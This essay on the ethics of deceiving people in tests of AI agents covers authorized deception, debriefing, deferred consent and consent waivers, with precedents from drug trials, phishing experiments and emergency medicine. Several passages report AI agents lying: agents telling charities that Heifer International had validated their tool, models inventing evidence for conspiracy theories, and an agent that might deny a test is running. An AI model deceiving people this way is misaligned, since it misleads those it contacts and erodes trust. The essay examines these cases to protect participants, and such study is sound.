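Researchers often use milder wording. One drug study warned that some information "may be inaccurate", although its design required lying to some participants, and Miller and colleagues call that wording an understatement at best. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* proposes a warning that names the subject researchers may deceive people about and rules out deception about anything else. A form for hall managers could allow deception about who is writing and why, but not about money, dates or legal threats. But if the form mentioned deception about whether the writer is human, managers would start looking for an AI, so the permitted subject has to be broad enough to hide the actual lie.

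People disagree about which deceptions are acceptable. In interviews for *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, only one person, a psychiatrist, thought deceiving people in research was intrinsically unethical, but no proposed method won general support.

Warning people that they may be deceived could make them suspicious and distort the results. In an early test described by Miller and colleagues, Wiener and Erker had 68 psychology students judge responsibility in a rape case from trial transcripts, and misinformed some of them about the verdict. Half the students had first read that "you may be purposefully misinformed", and their judgements did not differ from the others'. But psychology students may expect deception even without a warning, so the unwarned half could have been nearly as suspicious.

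Martin and Katz, in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, randomly gave some of 40 adults Miller and colleagues' paragraph on authorized deception. They told everyone that they were testing a painkilling cream, which was really moisturiser. At first they secretly lowered the heat on skin treated with this cream, so that it seemed to work. Then they applied the same heat to skin with the "painkiller" and skin with an ordinary cream. The supposed painkiller reduced pain by 1.05 points out of 10 among people who had agreed to deception and by 1.40 points among the rest.

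That difference could easily be chance, and Martin and Katz conclude that the warning did not harm the placebo effect, recruitment or retention. Most people who received the warning preferred having it. But the experiment was small. If the two groups were the same size, the figures are also compatible with the warning reducing the placebo effect by as much as 1.6 points, which would eliminate it.

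Goo, Frangos and colleagues, in *Attitudes and Perceptions Toward Authorized Deception*, used a similar fake cream with 78 people, 32 of whom had fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition. The researchers told participants they would receive misleading information at some point, and nobody withdrew after reading this. In a later survey, 43 of 47 respondents had little or no concern about the deception. But of the 42 who gave usable answers about guessing, 26 had tried to work out what the deception was, and 14 of those said they had guessed correctly.

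If a third of participants guessed the secret, many agent trials would have a serious problem. In a pain study, a person who suspects the cream may still feel some relief, because the earlier, milder heat led her to expect it. But a hall manager who suspects an AI can write a different reply. As with a research notice, suspicion matters less in trials that compare two agents than in trials that report how many people one agent fooled.

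If the warning puts people off joining, the sample may become less typical. Miller and colleagues reply that people who decline for this reason do not want researchers to deceive them, which is a reason to warn them.

### Debriefing and its effects

In a debriefing, researchers reveal what they did, explain why, correct any false beliefs they caused and offer to remove the person's data. A researcher from the booking team might tell the manager that there was no party and that an AI wrote the emails, then explain what the team was testing. The manager also needs to know that the date is free again and that the agent invented the lower price it quoted from a rival hall. The researcher would then offer to delete her replies. Oklahoma State University uses the term "dehoaxing" for convincing people that researchers deceived them. This can take effort, since someone who has just learned that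 researchers lied to her has reason to doubt what they tell her next.

A standard debriefing does not always correct the false belief. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, showed people false claims about COVID-19. Vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher among people who saw the claims than among those who saw harmless content, and still 8.4 points higher among people who received a standard debriefing before answering. Debriefing worked more reliably on non-political myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

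Clayton and colleagues then tested a more demanding debriefing. Right after the measurements, participants read a detailed fact-check and had to affirm that they had seen false information for the purpose of research. In two experiments, with 2,789 and 1,983 people, this made beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no detectable effect. Some people may have only repeated what they had affirmed a moment earlier, and Clayton and colleagues call for research on whether the change is sincere and lasts.

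An agent's lie about a rival hall's price is more like the myth about toilets than a claim about vaccines, so a plain correction will probably be enough. Trials of political persuasion need the more demanding kind of correction.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used an AI to produce the correction. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. The consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate, and the researchers did not hide that participants were talking to an AI. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a model without its usual safeguards. When the AI argued for the theory, belief in it rose by 13.6 points out of 100.

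Those participants then read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. Next they talked to a fresh copy of a model, which was given the whole earlier conversation and the first AI's instructions and told to rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is good evidence that a conversation can undo the effect of unscripted lies, but the researchers measured belief immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show that the correction lasts.

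Other experiments have followed people for longer. In *Debriefing works*, a study of fake news, false beliefs and false memories were less common a week after a detailed debriefing, and people no longer believed most of the memories that persisted. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* also reports that debriefing undid the beliefs that doctored videos had created, but its results for memories were less clear. After a debriefing, a manager may accept that an agent invented a complaint about a caterer and still associate that caterer with complaints.

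*Unringing the bell* reports that very few people kept a false memory or belief three days after debriefing. But only 101 of 123 participants answered the follow-up survey, and those who resented the deception may have been less likely to reply.

### The Indiana phishing experiment

Phishing emails appear to come from a trusted sender and trick people into giving away passwords or other sensitive information. Experiments with fake phishing emails are the closest precedent for agent trials that send strangers misleading messages. In April 2005, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues collected students' names and friendships from social networking sites and emailed students at Indiana University who did not know they were in a study (*Social Phishing*, 2005). Some messages appeared to come from a friend, and others from an unknown person with a university address. Each linked to a site outside the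 university that asked for the student's university password. The researchers checked the passwords through the university's system without storing them.

In one university study, 349 of 487 students (72 per cent) entered a valid password after getting an email that appeared to come from a friend, compared with 15 of 94 (16 per cent) who got one from a stranger. The university's ethics committee had waived consent because telling students beforehand would have changed the result.

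Afterwards, the researchers sent a debriefing email to all 1,731 people involved, with a link to a website where they could comment anonymously. The campus support centre received 30 complaints, and the researchers excluded seven people from the study at their request. Most of the 440 comments posted in three days were supportive, but some students called the study unethical or illegal and wanted the university to expel or prosecute the researchers. Nobody who commented admitted falling for the deceptive email. Complaining could mean admitting to a mistake, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that few people minded.

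The 1,731 people included 810 whose addresses the researchers had used as false senders. In an agent trial, these 810 would be bystanders. Some heard from puzzled friends, thought their computers had a virus, and may have changed their passwords or installed security software for no reason. Others believed the researchers had broken into their email accounts. Outsiders posted offensive messages on the debriefing website about students who had complained, and the researchers eventually closed the site.

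Recruiting people first avoids much of this. In research published by the Australian Institute of Criminology (2020), 138 students who had signed up during a university orientation week received fake phishing emails over several months in 2017. Recruited people may be more watchful than the public, so their results should be interpreted differently.

If a quarter of recruited students spotted every test email and the rest behaved as the Indiana students did, the success rate would fall from 72 to 54 per cent for the friend's email and from 16 to 12 per cent for the stranger's. Both rates would be too low, but the friend's email would still work 4.5 times as often. A recruited sample can therefore show which of two AI-written messages is more dangerous, even if it understates how dangerous each is. If recruits were more suspicious of strangers than of friends, however, the ratio would be too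 high.

Testing people without their knowledge gives a better estimate of the actual success rate. In *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz describe ethics and accuracy as conflicting requirements in such work. Researchers can sometimes partly reconcile the two by limiting what the message can do. In another Indiana experiment, the link in a fake eBay message led to the real eBay site, and the researchers learned only that the person had logged in.

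### Studies in 2026 that hid facts from volunteers

In several experiments in 2026, researchers withheld important facts from people who had agreed to take part. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired 6,923 people with either an AI or a human, such as a champion debater or a professional charity fundraiser, without telling them which. Because some partners were human, the researchers could withhold this without lying.

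The AI changed people's views on policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than the fundraisers did. Researchers can copy this arrangement to measure real behaviour, since participants could lose only the bonus.

However, participants could probably often guess whether they were talking to an AI, because it typically wrote 294 words in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, people rated it as more humanlike, but it was no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching. The researchers attribute its reduced persuasiveness mainly to the AI making fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. A team that slows its agent to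 disguise it may therefore make it less effective, and the results may not apply to the unmodified agent.

Yun and colleagues revealed information in stages to learn what people thought before and after hearing the truth. Twenty-two adults talked with the chatbot Day over several weeks without knowing that its instructions made it either pursue one topic persistently or change the subject often. In an interview, each participant first reviewed their own conversations, then saw excerpts from other people's. The researchers then revealed Day's goals and the personal profile it had been using, explained the deception, and offered to withdraw the participant's data.

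In the interview, Yun and colleagues recorded participants' own explanations before correcting them. Learning about the instructions made some participants feel more in control, while others were disillusioned by how much planning lay behind the friendly conversation. Because this disclosure can itself upset people, the ethics committee for a trial like this should review the interview as well as the chats.

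| Study | What people knew beforehand | What the researchers hid or misstated | What the design can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagatic and colleagues | Nothing | The study and the sender's identity | How many unsuspecting people fall for a message |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | That they were in a study | Whether their partner was a human or an AI | Which partner is more persuasive with willing participants |
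| Yun and colleagues | That Day was an AI and others might read the chats | Day's goals and conversational strategies | How people's view of an AI changes when they learn its instructions |
| Costello and colleagues | That information might be inaccurate | Which of the AI's claims were false | How far false claims change beliefs, and whether correction reverses this |

All three designs from 2026 are open to selection error, which Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in theirs.

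### Problems with real agents

Debriefing requires finding the people the agent misled. Goo and colleagues enrolled their participants in person and still reached only 65 of 78 for the debriefing. A team may know a target only by an email address, and the target may have passed the agent's claims to others. The AI Village agents told charities that Heifer International had validated the agents' benefits tool. A proper correction would have had to reach each of those charities as well as Heifer.

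The software that sends the agent's messages can record every recipient, which gives the team a list of direct targets. To find bystanders, the team could ask the hall manager who else worked on the request, and then explain the test to her assistant too. The debriefing may look suspicious, since an unexpected email claiming that an earlier one was fake resembles phishing. It should come from a named person and give a phone number that the recipient can check independently on the organisation's website.

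Agents also tell lies that nobody approved. Under agreed deception, a committee confirms that the consent form describes the main risks, but it can't check statements an agent will make up later. Costello and colleagues told four newer models to argue for a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence. The share of false claims ranged from 3.6 per cent for GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory, to 88.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. By approving this same instruction, a committee would have allowed very different amounts of lying, depending on the model.

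The team can't rely on targets to report the lies. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The team has to read the transcripts, or have a second model check them as Costello and colleagues did, and correct each false statement. This still misses some deception, because true facts can be chosen to give a false impression. That was partly how the AI in Costello and colleagues' work raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.55 points even when told to use only accurate information. A correction therefore has to address what the target now believes as well as the individual statements.

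For some people, the debriefing is the worst part of the study. The Indiana experiment with fake eBay messages had no debriefing, because learning about the test seemed to be the only part that could harm anyone. That reasoning is convincing only if the message left people with no false belief and caused them almost no inconvenience or loss. It would not justify failing to debrief a hall manager who is still holding a date for a made-up party.

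*Reactions to treatment debriefing among the participants of a placebo controlled trial* warns that patients may feel embarrassment, mistrust and disillusionment when they learn that they improved on a placebo. It recommends asking people, when they consent, whether they will want to know which treatment they had. An agent team could ask panel members the same question, provided it still corrected any false belief that could affect their work. People who never joined a panel won't have been asked, so the team could send them a short message that says the enquiry was part of a study, withdraws any booking and corrects the false claims, with a link to the full explanation for anyone who wants it.

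## Deferred consent

With deferred consent, researchers enrol people first, explain the study afterwards, and then ask whether they will continue and let the team use their data. Emergency doctors use it to test treatments on patients who are unconscious or too ill to decide, and who need help before anyone can find a relative and explain the trial properly.

### One patient's path through a trial

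*Perspectives of ICU Patients on Deferred Consent* (Van der Wal, Grim and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial called ICONIC, which compared two oxygen targets for patients on ventilators in eight Dutch intensive-care units and one Italian unit. Suppose an ambulance brings in a woman whose heart stopped at home, and doctors put a breathing tube into her windpipe and connect her to a ventilator. Adults are eligible if their doctors expect them to need the ventilator for at least 24 hours. Within two hours of inserting the tube, the team randomly assigns her a lower or higher target for the oxygen in her blood, which her doctors would otherwise have had to choose themselves.

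Her husband is probably the first person the team can ask. Once he is able to take it in, a researcher explains the trial and asks whether she may stay in it. If she wakes soon enough to decide, the researcher can ask her instead. She stays in the trial if either of them agrees. If they refuse, or if no one has consented after five days, the team excludes her. By then she has already spent hours or days at a randomly assigned oxygen level, which a refusal cannot undo. In ICONIC, 664 patients stayed in the trial and 125, about one in six, left because they or their representatives refused.

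Some researchers dislike the name "deferred consent" because it wrongly implies that people can consent to something that has already happened (Ross, Parker and colleagues, 2024, *Emergency research without prior consent*). The husband can agree only to the rest of the trial and, in some countries, the use of the data.

### Legal conditions

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which covers trials of medicines, lets researchers enrol a patient first only under six conditions. Article 35, in the chapter *Protection of Subjects and Informed Consent*, sets them out:

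- A sudden life-threatening or otherwise serious condition prevents the patient from receiving information and consenting.
- Researchers have scientific grounds to expect that taking part could directly benefit the patient's health or diagnosis.
- They cannot inform the patient's legal representative and get consent while the treatment could still work.
- The investigator knows of no earlier objection from the patient.
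- The trial concerns the condition that makes consent impossible, and researchers can run it only in emergencies.
- The trial adds no more than minimal risk and burden to those of standard treatment.

Researchers must then seek consent without undue delay. If a representative agrees, they must ask the patient again as soon as she can decide.

Canada's conditions are similar but allow more risk. *The Consent Process* (2022), a chapter of the national research ethics policy, TCPS 2, allows an emergency trial to be riskier than effective standard care if the prospect of direct benefit to the patient clearly justifies the added risk. Researchers must also document their efforts to reach someone who can decide for the patient.

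Countries differ more over the data, as Ross and colleagues' comparison shows.

| Place | What researchers need for the patient to continue | Data already collected from someone who refuses | If the patient dies before anyone can be asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Consent | Researchers must tell the person of the right to object to its use | EU rules do not require them to tell the family |
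| Canada | Consent | The person can have it withdrawn unless that is impossible, impracticable or inappropriate | They must tell the family where possible, practicable and appropriate |
| United Kingdom (medicines) | Consent | The rules do not say, so an ethics committee may decide | The rules do not require them to tell the family |
| United States | Notice, with a chance to leave | Researchers may keep it | They must tell the family if feasible |

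None of these rules requires consent to use the data of a patient who dies before the team can reach a representative. Excluding such patients can greatly change a trial's results. *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* (Eussen, van de Koolwijk and colleagues, 2026) covers 88 patients from the Dutch INCEPTION trial, which tested a machine that pumps and oxygenates the blood of people in cardiac arrest. Fifty-seven died before anyone could consent, and Dutch law waives consent in such cases. After a year, 17 of the 88 (19 per cent) were alive and in good neurological condition. Without the 57, the figure would have been 17 of 31, or 55 per cent.

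Some families never learn that their relative was in a trial. According to *Systematic analysis of approaches used in cardiac arrest trials to inform relatives*, British teams have usually not contacted relatives of patients who died, to spare them further distress. Some teams put general information about the trial where relatives might come across it and leave them to ask.

### What patients and the public think

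Eussen and colleagues asked INCEPTION survivors and relatives whether it had been right to enrol the patient without prior consent. Of 32 respondents, 26 (81.3 per cent) thought so and three (9.4 per cent) did not. But the researchers had hoped to reach 105 people, and respondents answered a median of 4.6 years after the resuscitation. Two of the three opponents were relatives of patients who had died before anyone could consent. Only eight people from the 57 families in that group answered, so the survey provides the least evidence about cases where the researchers had not asked anyone for consent.

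The ICONIC survey was larger, and its respondents were less enthusiastic. Van der Wal and colleagues heard from 197 of 362 patients about six months after enrolment. Of these, 61 per cent were content that the study had started without their consent, 25 per cent were neutral and only one person was not content. Most of the rest did not know or gave another answer. However, 59 per cent did not know they had been in the study. Only 21 of the 61 patients who had signed a consent form themselves remembered doing so. People who first learn of a trial from a questionnaire after recovering are reacting more to the idea of it than to the experience.

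For *Attitudes Towards Clinical Research in Acute Illness* (2026), Bentzer, Nielsen and colleagues surveyed 2,086 adults from the Swedish general public in 2020 and 2023, with a response rate of 50 per cent. In a hypothetical emergency with no time to consult a relative, 82 per cent said they would definitely or probably take part in clinical research. In practice they mostly couldn't, because Swedish law requires a court to appoint a patient's representative, which takes too long in an emergency. Fewer than 1 per cent wanted a lawyer or similar official to represent them, while 81 per cent named a close relative.

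Other surveys have had very different results. Van der Wal and colleagues cite a stroke trial in which 78 per cent of patients disagreed with deferred consent. In a later survey, 87 per cent of stroke patients and representatives found it acceptable. Its researchers thought the earlier group had poorly understood how the trial worked. They may be right, but people who approve of deferred consent may not understand how a trial works any better.

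The surveys also miss many of the people most likely to object. Van der Wal and colleagues surveyed only patients for whom they had obtained deferred consent, which excluded the 125 who had refused. If all 125 had answered and none had been content, the share of content patients would have fallen from 61 to about 37 per cent, though patients can refuse a trial without objecting to its consent procedure. *Deferred Consent in an Acute Stroke Trial* acknowledges a similar gap, since its survey left out patients who had declined further research and the relatives of patients who had died.

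People can be satisfied with when they were asked for consent and still have felt pressure to agree. Tippmann, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Parental perceptions of informed consent in a study of tracheal intubations*, surveyed parents whose newborn babies had been in a trial of breathing-tube insertion. About 83 per cent were satisfied with the timing, whether they were asked before or after enrolment. Six of the 31 parents asked afterwards had felt some pressure to agree, compared with two of the 29 asked beforehand. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance, but two ICONIC patients also said they had felt forced to consent because the study had already begun.

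An ethics committee can reasonably conclude that most people who survive, remain in a trial and answer a questionnaire do not resent deferred consent. It can't infer that a particular patient would have agreed, and a majority cannot consent for the minority. The approval may also not carry over to tests of AI agents. INCEPTION respondents who explained their views mentioned improving medical care and the difficulty of asking during an emergency. The difficulty of asking would not apply to a hall manager who learns that she has just spent an hour haggling with a company's booking agent, because there was time to ask her first.

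### When asking is possible but would spoil the result

A team testing an agent could ask the hall manager for consent beforehand, but waits only to protect the result. The Canadian policy treats this as a separate exception from the one for emergencies. Its example is a study of whether people return a wallet dropped in the street, which would be pointless if they knew a researcher had staged the drop and was watching.

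Researchers using this exception may not expose people to more than minimal risk, whatever the possible benefits. They must show that asking for consent first would make it impossible or impracticable to answer the research question, and inconvenience alone does not count as impracticable. If another design would allow fuller disclosure and still answer the question, they must use it. Where possible, they must also explain the study afterwards and let people withdraw their data.

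One argument for treating the two exceptions alike is that emergency research also depends on the value of the result. Doctors could leave unconscious patients out of trials and give them the usual treatment. Committees allow the trials because nobody could otherwise learn how to treat such patients better. If the need for knowledge can justify enrolling someone in a resuscitation trial without consent, it seems odd that it could never justify sending a manager a short email about the price of a hall without hers. The manager also risks far less than the patient, and she can refuse the use of her data the next day.

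But the woman on the ventilator needs treatment whether or not there is a trial, and both the EU and Canadian rules require some prospect that taking part will benefit her. The manager had no need of a fake enquiry and gets no such benefit from it. The patient's illness has also taken away her ability to decide, and the researchers try to restore her choice as soon as they can. The manager is able to decide from the start, but the researchers prevent her from doing so by not asking. Some managers would say no if asked first, and deferring the question ensures that the team approaches them anyway.

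A defender of the agent trial could reply that the wallet study does the same to passers-by, and few people think it wrongs them. This is a good reply for brief, harmless encounters, but it gets weaker as the agent takes more of someone's time or tells more lies.

In some agent trials, a team can therefore justify asking for consent later if asking first would spoil the result, but it should not accept as much risk as the rules for emergency research allow. The team also has to show that it could not answer its question with a standing panel. A panel would probably be enough to compare two booking agents, but not to learn how people respond when they have never thought about being tested.

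The European rule about earlier objections would be useful here too, because a person who has already refused should not have to refuse again after the test. Before the agent writes to anyone, the team could check for a published policy against automated enquiries or unattended agents, as Matplotlib had, and exclude anyone who has one.

A late refusal can also usually change less in a trial of an agent. If the woman's husband says no on the second day, the trial no longer governs her remaining days on the ventilator. An agent's exchange with the hall manager is usually over by the time the team asks, so the manager has nothing left to stop. The team can delete her emails, but it cannot give back the hour she lost or the customer she turned away. In trials that run for weeks, the team could ask after the first exchange and accept that it will then be measuring people who know about the trial.

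### Consent after meeting a robot

*Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) reports a 2022 study that tested a version of deferred consent on a New York plaza. On weekday afternoons over two weeks, researchers sitting nearby used small joysticks to drive two motorised trash barrels, one for recycling and one for other waste, among people at café tables. This was not a trial of an AI agent, but people on the plaza assumed that the barrels moved by themselves.

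Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024) put up no signs when they deployed robotic barrels in a public plaza. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* explains that signs might have kept some people away and attracted others who came only to see the robots. Instead, a researcher approached people after the cameras had recorded them interacting with a barrel, and asked for spoken consent to use the footage and to interview them. The team did not ask passers-by who were only incidentally involved, because it considered those encounters trivial. Cornell University's ethics committee had approved these changes to the usual consent process as minimal-risk research, and the organisation that manages the plaza had given written permission.

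The researcher usually waited to interview people until the robots had left or the people had dispersed, since an interview in plain view would have revealed to everyone nearby who was running the robots. Bystanders sometimes chatted to the hidden drivers about the robots, and a driver who claimed not to know who owned them would have been lying. After consulting the ethics office, the team decided that drivers would say the robots belonged to a university study and offer to answer questions later. A team testing an agent should likewise write an answer in advance for a manager who asks whether she is in an experiment, since the agent might otherwise deny it.

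Bu, Fischer and Ju analysed 274 interactions but interviewed only 65 people or groups. One interviewer could not reach everyone, and people who disliked the robot barrels tended to leave or refuse. Those who did talk wanted to know who had deployed the barrels and whether they were a product, an art project or a city service, and said or showed that the answer affected how they behaved. That effect supports the decision not to put up signs. It also suggests that some people would have kept their distance if they had known, and a friendly interview afterwards does not put that right.

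Treating passers-by as trivially affected was reasonable for someone who walked past a slow-moving barrel, although each barrel carried a camera that recorded video and sound in every direction. But this depended on the place. When the team temporarily moved to a traffic island with a subway entrance in the middle, people complained repeatedly that the robots were a danger. Nor would the same reasoning cover the hall manager's assistant, who loses an hour. Before a team leaves bystanders out of deferred consent in an agent trial, it should find out how much the agent affected them.

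### How withdrawals change the result

Letting people withdraw their data can bias a study when their decision depends on what happened in the test. In the discount experiment, suppose the agent gives 1,000 hall managers an invented reason for wanting a discount, such as a charity's tight budget, and gives another 1,000 no reason. In the first group 30 per cent grant a discount, and in the second 20 per cent do, so the true effect is 10 percentage points. The team then explains the test and offers to delete the managers' data.

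Managers who gave a discount because of a made-up reason are the most likely to feel cheated. Suppose 20 per cent of them withdraw, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else.

| | With a reason | Without a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Managers contacted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Granted a discount | 300 | 200 |
| Granted a discount, then withdrew | 60 | 10 |
| Granted no discount, then withdrew | 35 | 40 |
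| Managers left in the data | 905 | 950 |
| Discounts left in the data | 240 (26.5%) | 190 (20.0%) |

The withdrawals reduce the measured effect from 10 points to about 6.5, although only 145 of the 2,000 managers withdrew. The 50 withdrawals from the no-reason group don't bias the result, because managers in that group were equally likely to withdraw whether or not they gave a discount.

The bias can also go the other way. If the agent's story mainly annoyed managers who had turned it down, and 20 per cent of them withdrew compared with 5 per cent of everyone else, the measured success rate with a reason would be 285 out of 845, or 33.7 per cent, and the effect would appear to be 13.7 points. A team that sees only the remaining data can't tell which of these has happened.

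Medical researchers have run into the same problem. *Informed consent in critically ill adults participating to a randomized trial* examines a trial in which researchers had to exclude 6.7 per cent of patients for lack of consent. A waiver covered patients who died early, so only survivors could refuse, and the death rate in the remaining data was too high. The researchers were not allowed to analyse the excluded patients' data, so they couldn't check how else those patients differed.

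One remedy is to keep anonymous outcome counts. In a stroke trial, *Dual thrombolytic therapy with mutant pro-urokinase and small bolus alteplase*, researchers erase the records of patients who refuse but keep anonymous entries showing whether each patient had a brain haemorrhage or died in hospital. Otherwise, if patients harmed by the treatment refused more often, the treatment would look safer than it was. The agent team could likewise count the discounts in each group before it sends any explanation, store the totals of 300 and 200, and then delete the emails of everyone who refuses, so the measured effect stays at 10 points. The team would lose the chance to study why those managers responded as they did, but this is acceptable because it respects their refusal.

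A manager might object even to being counted, and some trials allow for this. The analysis plan *Protocolized Evaluation of Permissive Blood Pressure Targets Versus Usual Care (PRESSURE)* keeps a minimal set of data after a refusal unless the family explicitly asks for its removal. *A randomised crossover trial of staff time with proned patients* does much the same for patients who decline. The Canadian policy lets a committee deny withdrawal if the researchers prove that it would skew the results. Whichever rule it adopts, the team should tell the managers what data it will keep.

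If the team does delete everything, it can still report the range of possible results, as long as it knows how many people withdrew from each group. In the example, 95 managers withdrew from the group with a reason and 50 from the group without one. To find the lowest possible effect, the team assumes that none of the 95 had given a discount and all of the 50 had. Both rates are then 240 out of 1,000, and the effect is zero. To find the highest, it assumes the reverse, which gives rates of 335 and 190 out of 1,000 and an effect of 14.5 points. This range includes the true effect of 10 points, but it also includes zero, and it does not account for chance variation.

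The team can narrow the range if it has good grounds to rule out the extremes. If withdrawals from the group without a reason were unrelated to the outcome, that group's true rate was 20 per cent, and the effect must be between 4 and 13.5 points. Asking people why they withdrew would help test that assumption, although nobody should have to answer.

People who never reply are a bigger problem for agent trials than people who refuse. In ICONIC, the team could talk to families at the hospital, and it excluded patients if it had no consent within five days. A team that emails 2,000 hall managers may hear back from only a few hundred. It can't count silence as agreement, but if it excludes everyone who doesn't reply, it will be studying only managers who answer emails from researchers.

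The team could use the wording of emails only from managers who say yes, and include those who don't reply only in the anonymous totals. *Deferred proxy consent* (Jansen, Kompanje and Bakker, 2009) recommends something comparable in emergency research, which is to use the data, with enough protection for privacy, when the study procedures end before anyone can ask the relatives. The managers who don't reply have still not agreed to anything, so the team would need an ethics committee's permission to use their data without consent.

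## Waived consent

A waiver from an ethics committee removes the need for consent, whereas deferred consent only delays the request for it. A team testing a booking agent might request a waiver for the whole trial, or only for the hall managers who never reply to its explanation of the trial.

### The five conditions

In the United States, a committee may waive consent under the Common Rule only if it finds, and records, that a study meets five conditions. The eCFR lists them:

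- The study involves no more than minimal risk to the participants.
- The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
- If the study uses private information or samples that identify people, the researchers could not practicably use them in a form that identifies nobody.
- Waiving consent will not adversely affect the participants' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, the researchers will give participants further relevant information afterwards.

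A committee can also grant an alteration, which drops or changes parts of the usual explanation but keeps the request for consent. An alteration can't drop the general requirements, such as understandable language and enough time to decide. It would let a team ask hall managers to join "a study of booking enquiries" without mentioning AI. An alteration has to meet the same five conditions as a full waiver, and a team that could run its study with an alteration has a poor case for a waiver.

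Until recently, researchers testing drugs or medical devices could go without consent only in emergencies and some military operations, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own consent rules. The FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) added the same five conditions to those rules from 22 January 2024. Some commenters on the draft objected that only the participant can judge whether a risk is minimal. The FDA answered that ethics committees have made this judgement for decades, but that doesn't show that participants would agree with the committees' decisions.

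A separate waiver in the Common Rule requires much less. If state or local officials run or approve a study of a public benefit or service programme, the committee needs to find only that the study fits this description and that it couldn't practicably be done without the waiver. The committee doesn't have to find that the risk is minimal or that the waiver leaves people's rights and welfare intact, although the general rule that risks must be reasonable still applies. A city trying out an agent that handles housing-benefit claims might qualify. Claimants can't take their claim to another city hall, so they have more need of a chance to refuse than hall managers do.

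### The dispute over "practicably"

In *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research*, Siriwardana, Smyth and colleagues (2025) compared 14 sets of guidelines from around the world. All 14 require minimal risk and some version of impracticability, but they word the impracticability condition differently. A systematic review by Laurijssen, van der Graaf and colleagues found that the meaning of impracticability remains unclear. SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health department on research ethics, has acknowledged that ethics committees struggle to apply the waiver conditions.

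To qualify for a waiver, a study must be impracticable with consent. According to the FDA, it need not be impossible, but a researcher's reluctance to ask is not a valid reason to waive consent. One person who commented on the FDA's draft reported that some committees read "impracticable" as "impossible", while others accept reluctance.

A looser reading, in British draft guidance from 2014 quoted by Siriwardana and colleagues, accepts a "disproportionate burden in terms of time and resources" as a reason to waive consent. SACHRP was stricter in 2008, recommending that convenience, cost and speed alone should never decide the question. The FDA considers that advice consistent with its own rule, but it accepts delay as a reason when the delay is long enough to raise scientific or ethical concerns. Its example is a study of a rare disease that would have to wait several years for new samples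 from people who had consented.

On the third reading, a study is impracticable with consent if asking would bias the result so badly that it no longer answers the question. SACHRP adds cases where asking would itself be an ethical problem. For example, researchers would have to identify the donors of unnamed blood samples before asking permission to use them. Tracing the hall manager's assistant to ask for her consent would likewise mean collecting her name and role.

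Whichever reading a committee adopts, it has to judge whether the research would be impracticable without a waiver, not whether asking for consent would be. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) makes this distinction in its guidance to researchers. A team that could easily ask every hall manager might still qualify, because the managers' answers would be useless once they knew about the study. If a team couldn't reach half the managers, it might not qualify, because studying the other half would be enough. The FDA's view is that research should use only people who consent if it can practicably do so and still be sound.

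Cost is a weak argument for waiving consent when a team is testing an agent, because an agent that can write 10,000 enquiries can also write 10,000 requests for consent. The team therefore has to rely on the scientific argument, which fails wherever the team could answer its research question using a standing panel.

### Waivers in ordinary medical care

Most experience with waivers comes from medicine. Zhang, Nicholls and colleagues (2021), in *Informed Consent in Pragmatic Trials*, examined 1,988 trials published between 2014 and 2019 that a search filter had identified as likely to be pragmatic. In 165 of them (8.3 per cent), the trial researchers reported a waiver or no consent for at least part of the trial. The share was 8.9 per cent among trials whose reports mentioned consent.

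Only 76 of the 165 trials run without consent gave a reason. Twenty-two cited minimal risk and 10 said that consent was infeasible. Another 22 said that the treatments were standard care or followed current guidelines, and six cited pragmatism or the need for widely applicable results. Zhang and colleagues point out that international guidelines don't accept the last two reasons. They also found that trials that began after 2013 had about twice the odds of running without consent as trials that began before 2010, after adjusting for other differences.

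The TiME trial tested whether longer dialysis sessions help people with kidney failure live longer. Laura Dember and colleagues, who published the results in 2019, randomised 266 dialysis centres instead of individual patients. Half the centres adopted a default session of at least 4.25 hours for new patients, and the others carried on as usual. The trial needed no research staff on site and enrolled 7,035 patients.

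The waiver made it easy to enrol patients but did not ensure that they followed the treatment, and many in the first group did not get longer sessions. Among the larger patients, on whom the main analysis relied, sessions averaged 216 minutes in the first group and 207 in the other. The researchers stopped the trial early and found no reduction in deaths or hospital stays, but a nine-minute difference was too small to test whether longer sessions help. They concluded that such trials need better ways to engage staff and patients.

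Another trial, iCOMPARE, drew a formal protest. Starting in 2015, researchers randomised 63 American training programmes for hospital doctors. Half kept the existing rules, which limited first-year doctors to 16-hour shifts, and half could schedule shifts of 28 hours or more within the same weekly limit. The ethics committee at the University of Pennsylvania waived consent. The campaign group Public Citizen and the American Medical Student Association complained to the federal office for research protections, arguing that long shifts expose young doctors to car crashes and needle injuries, and that neither the doctors nor their patients had consented.

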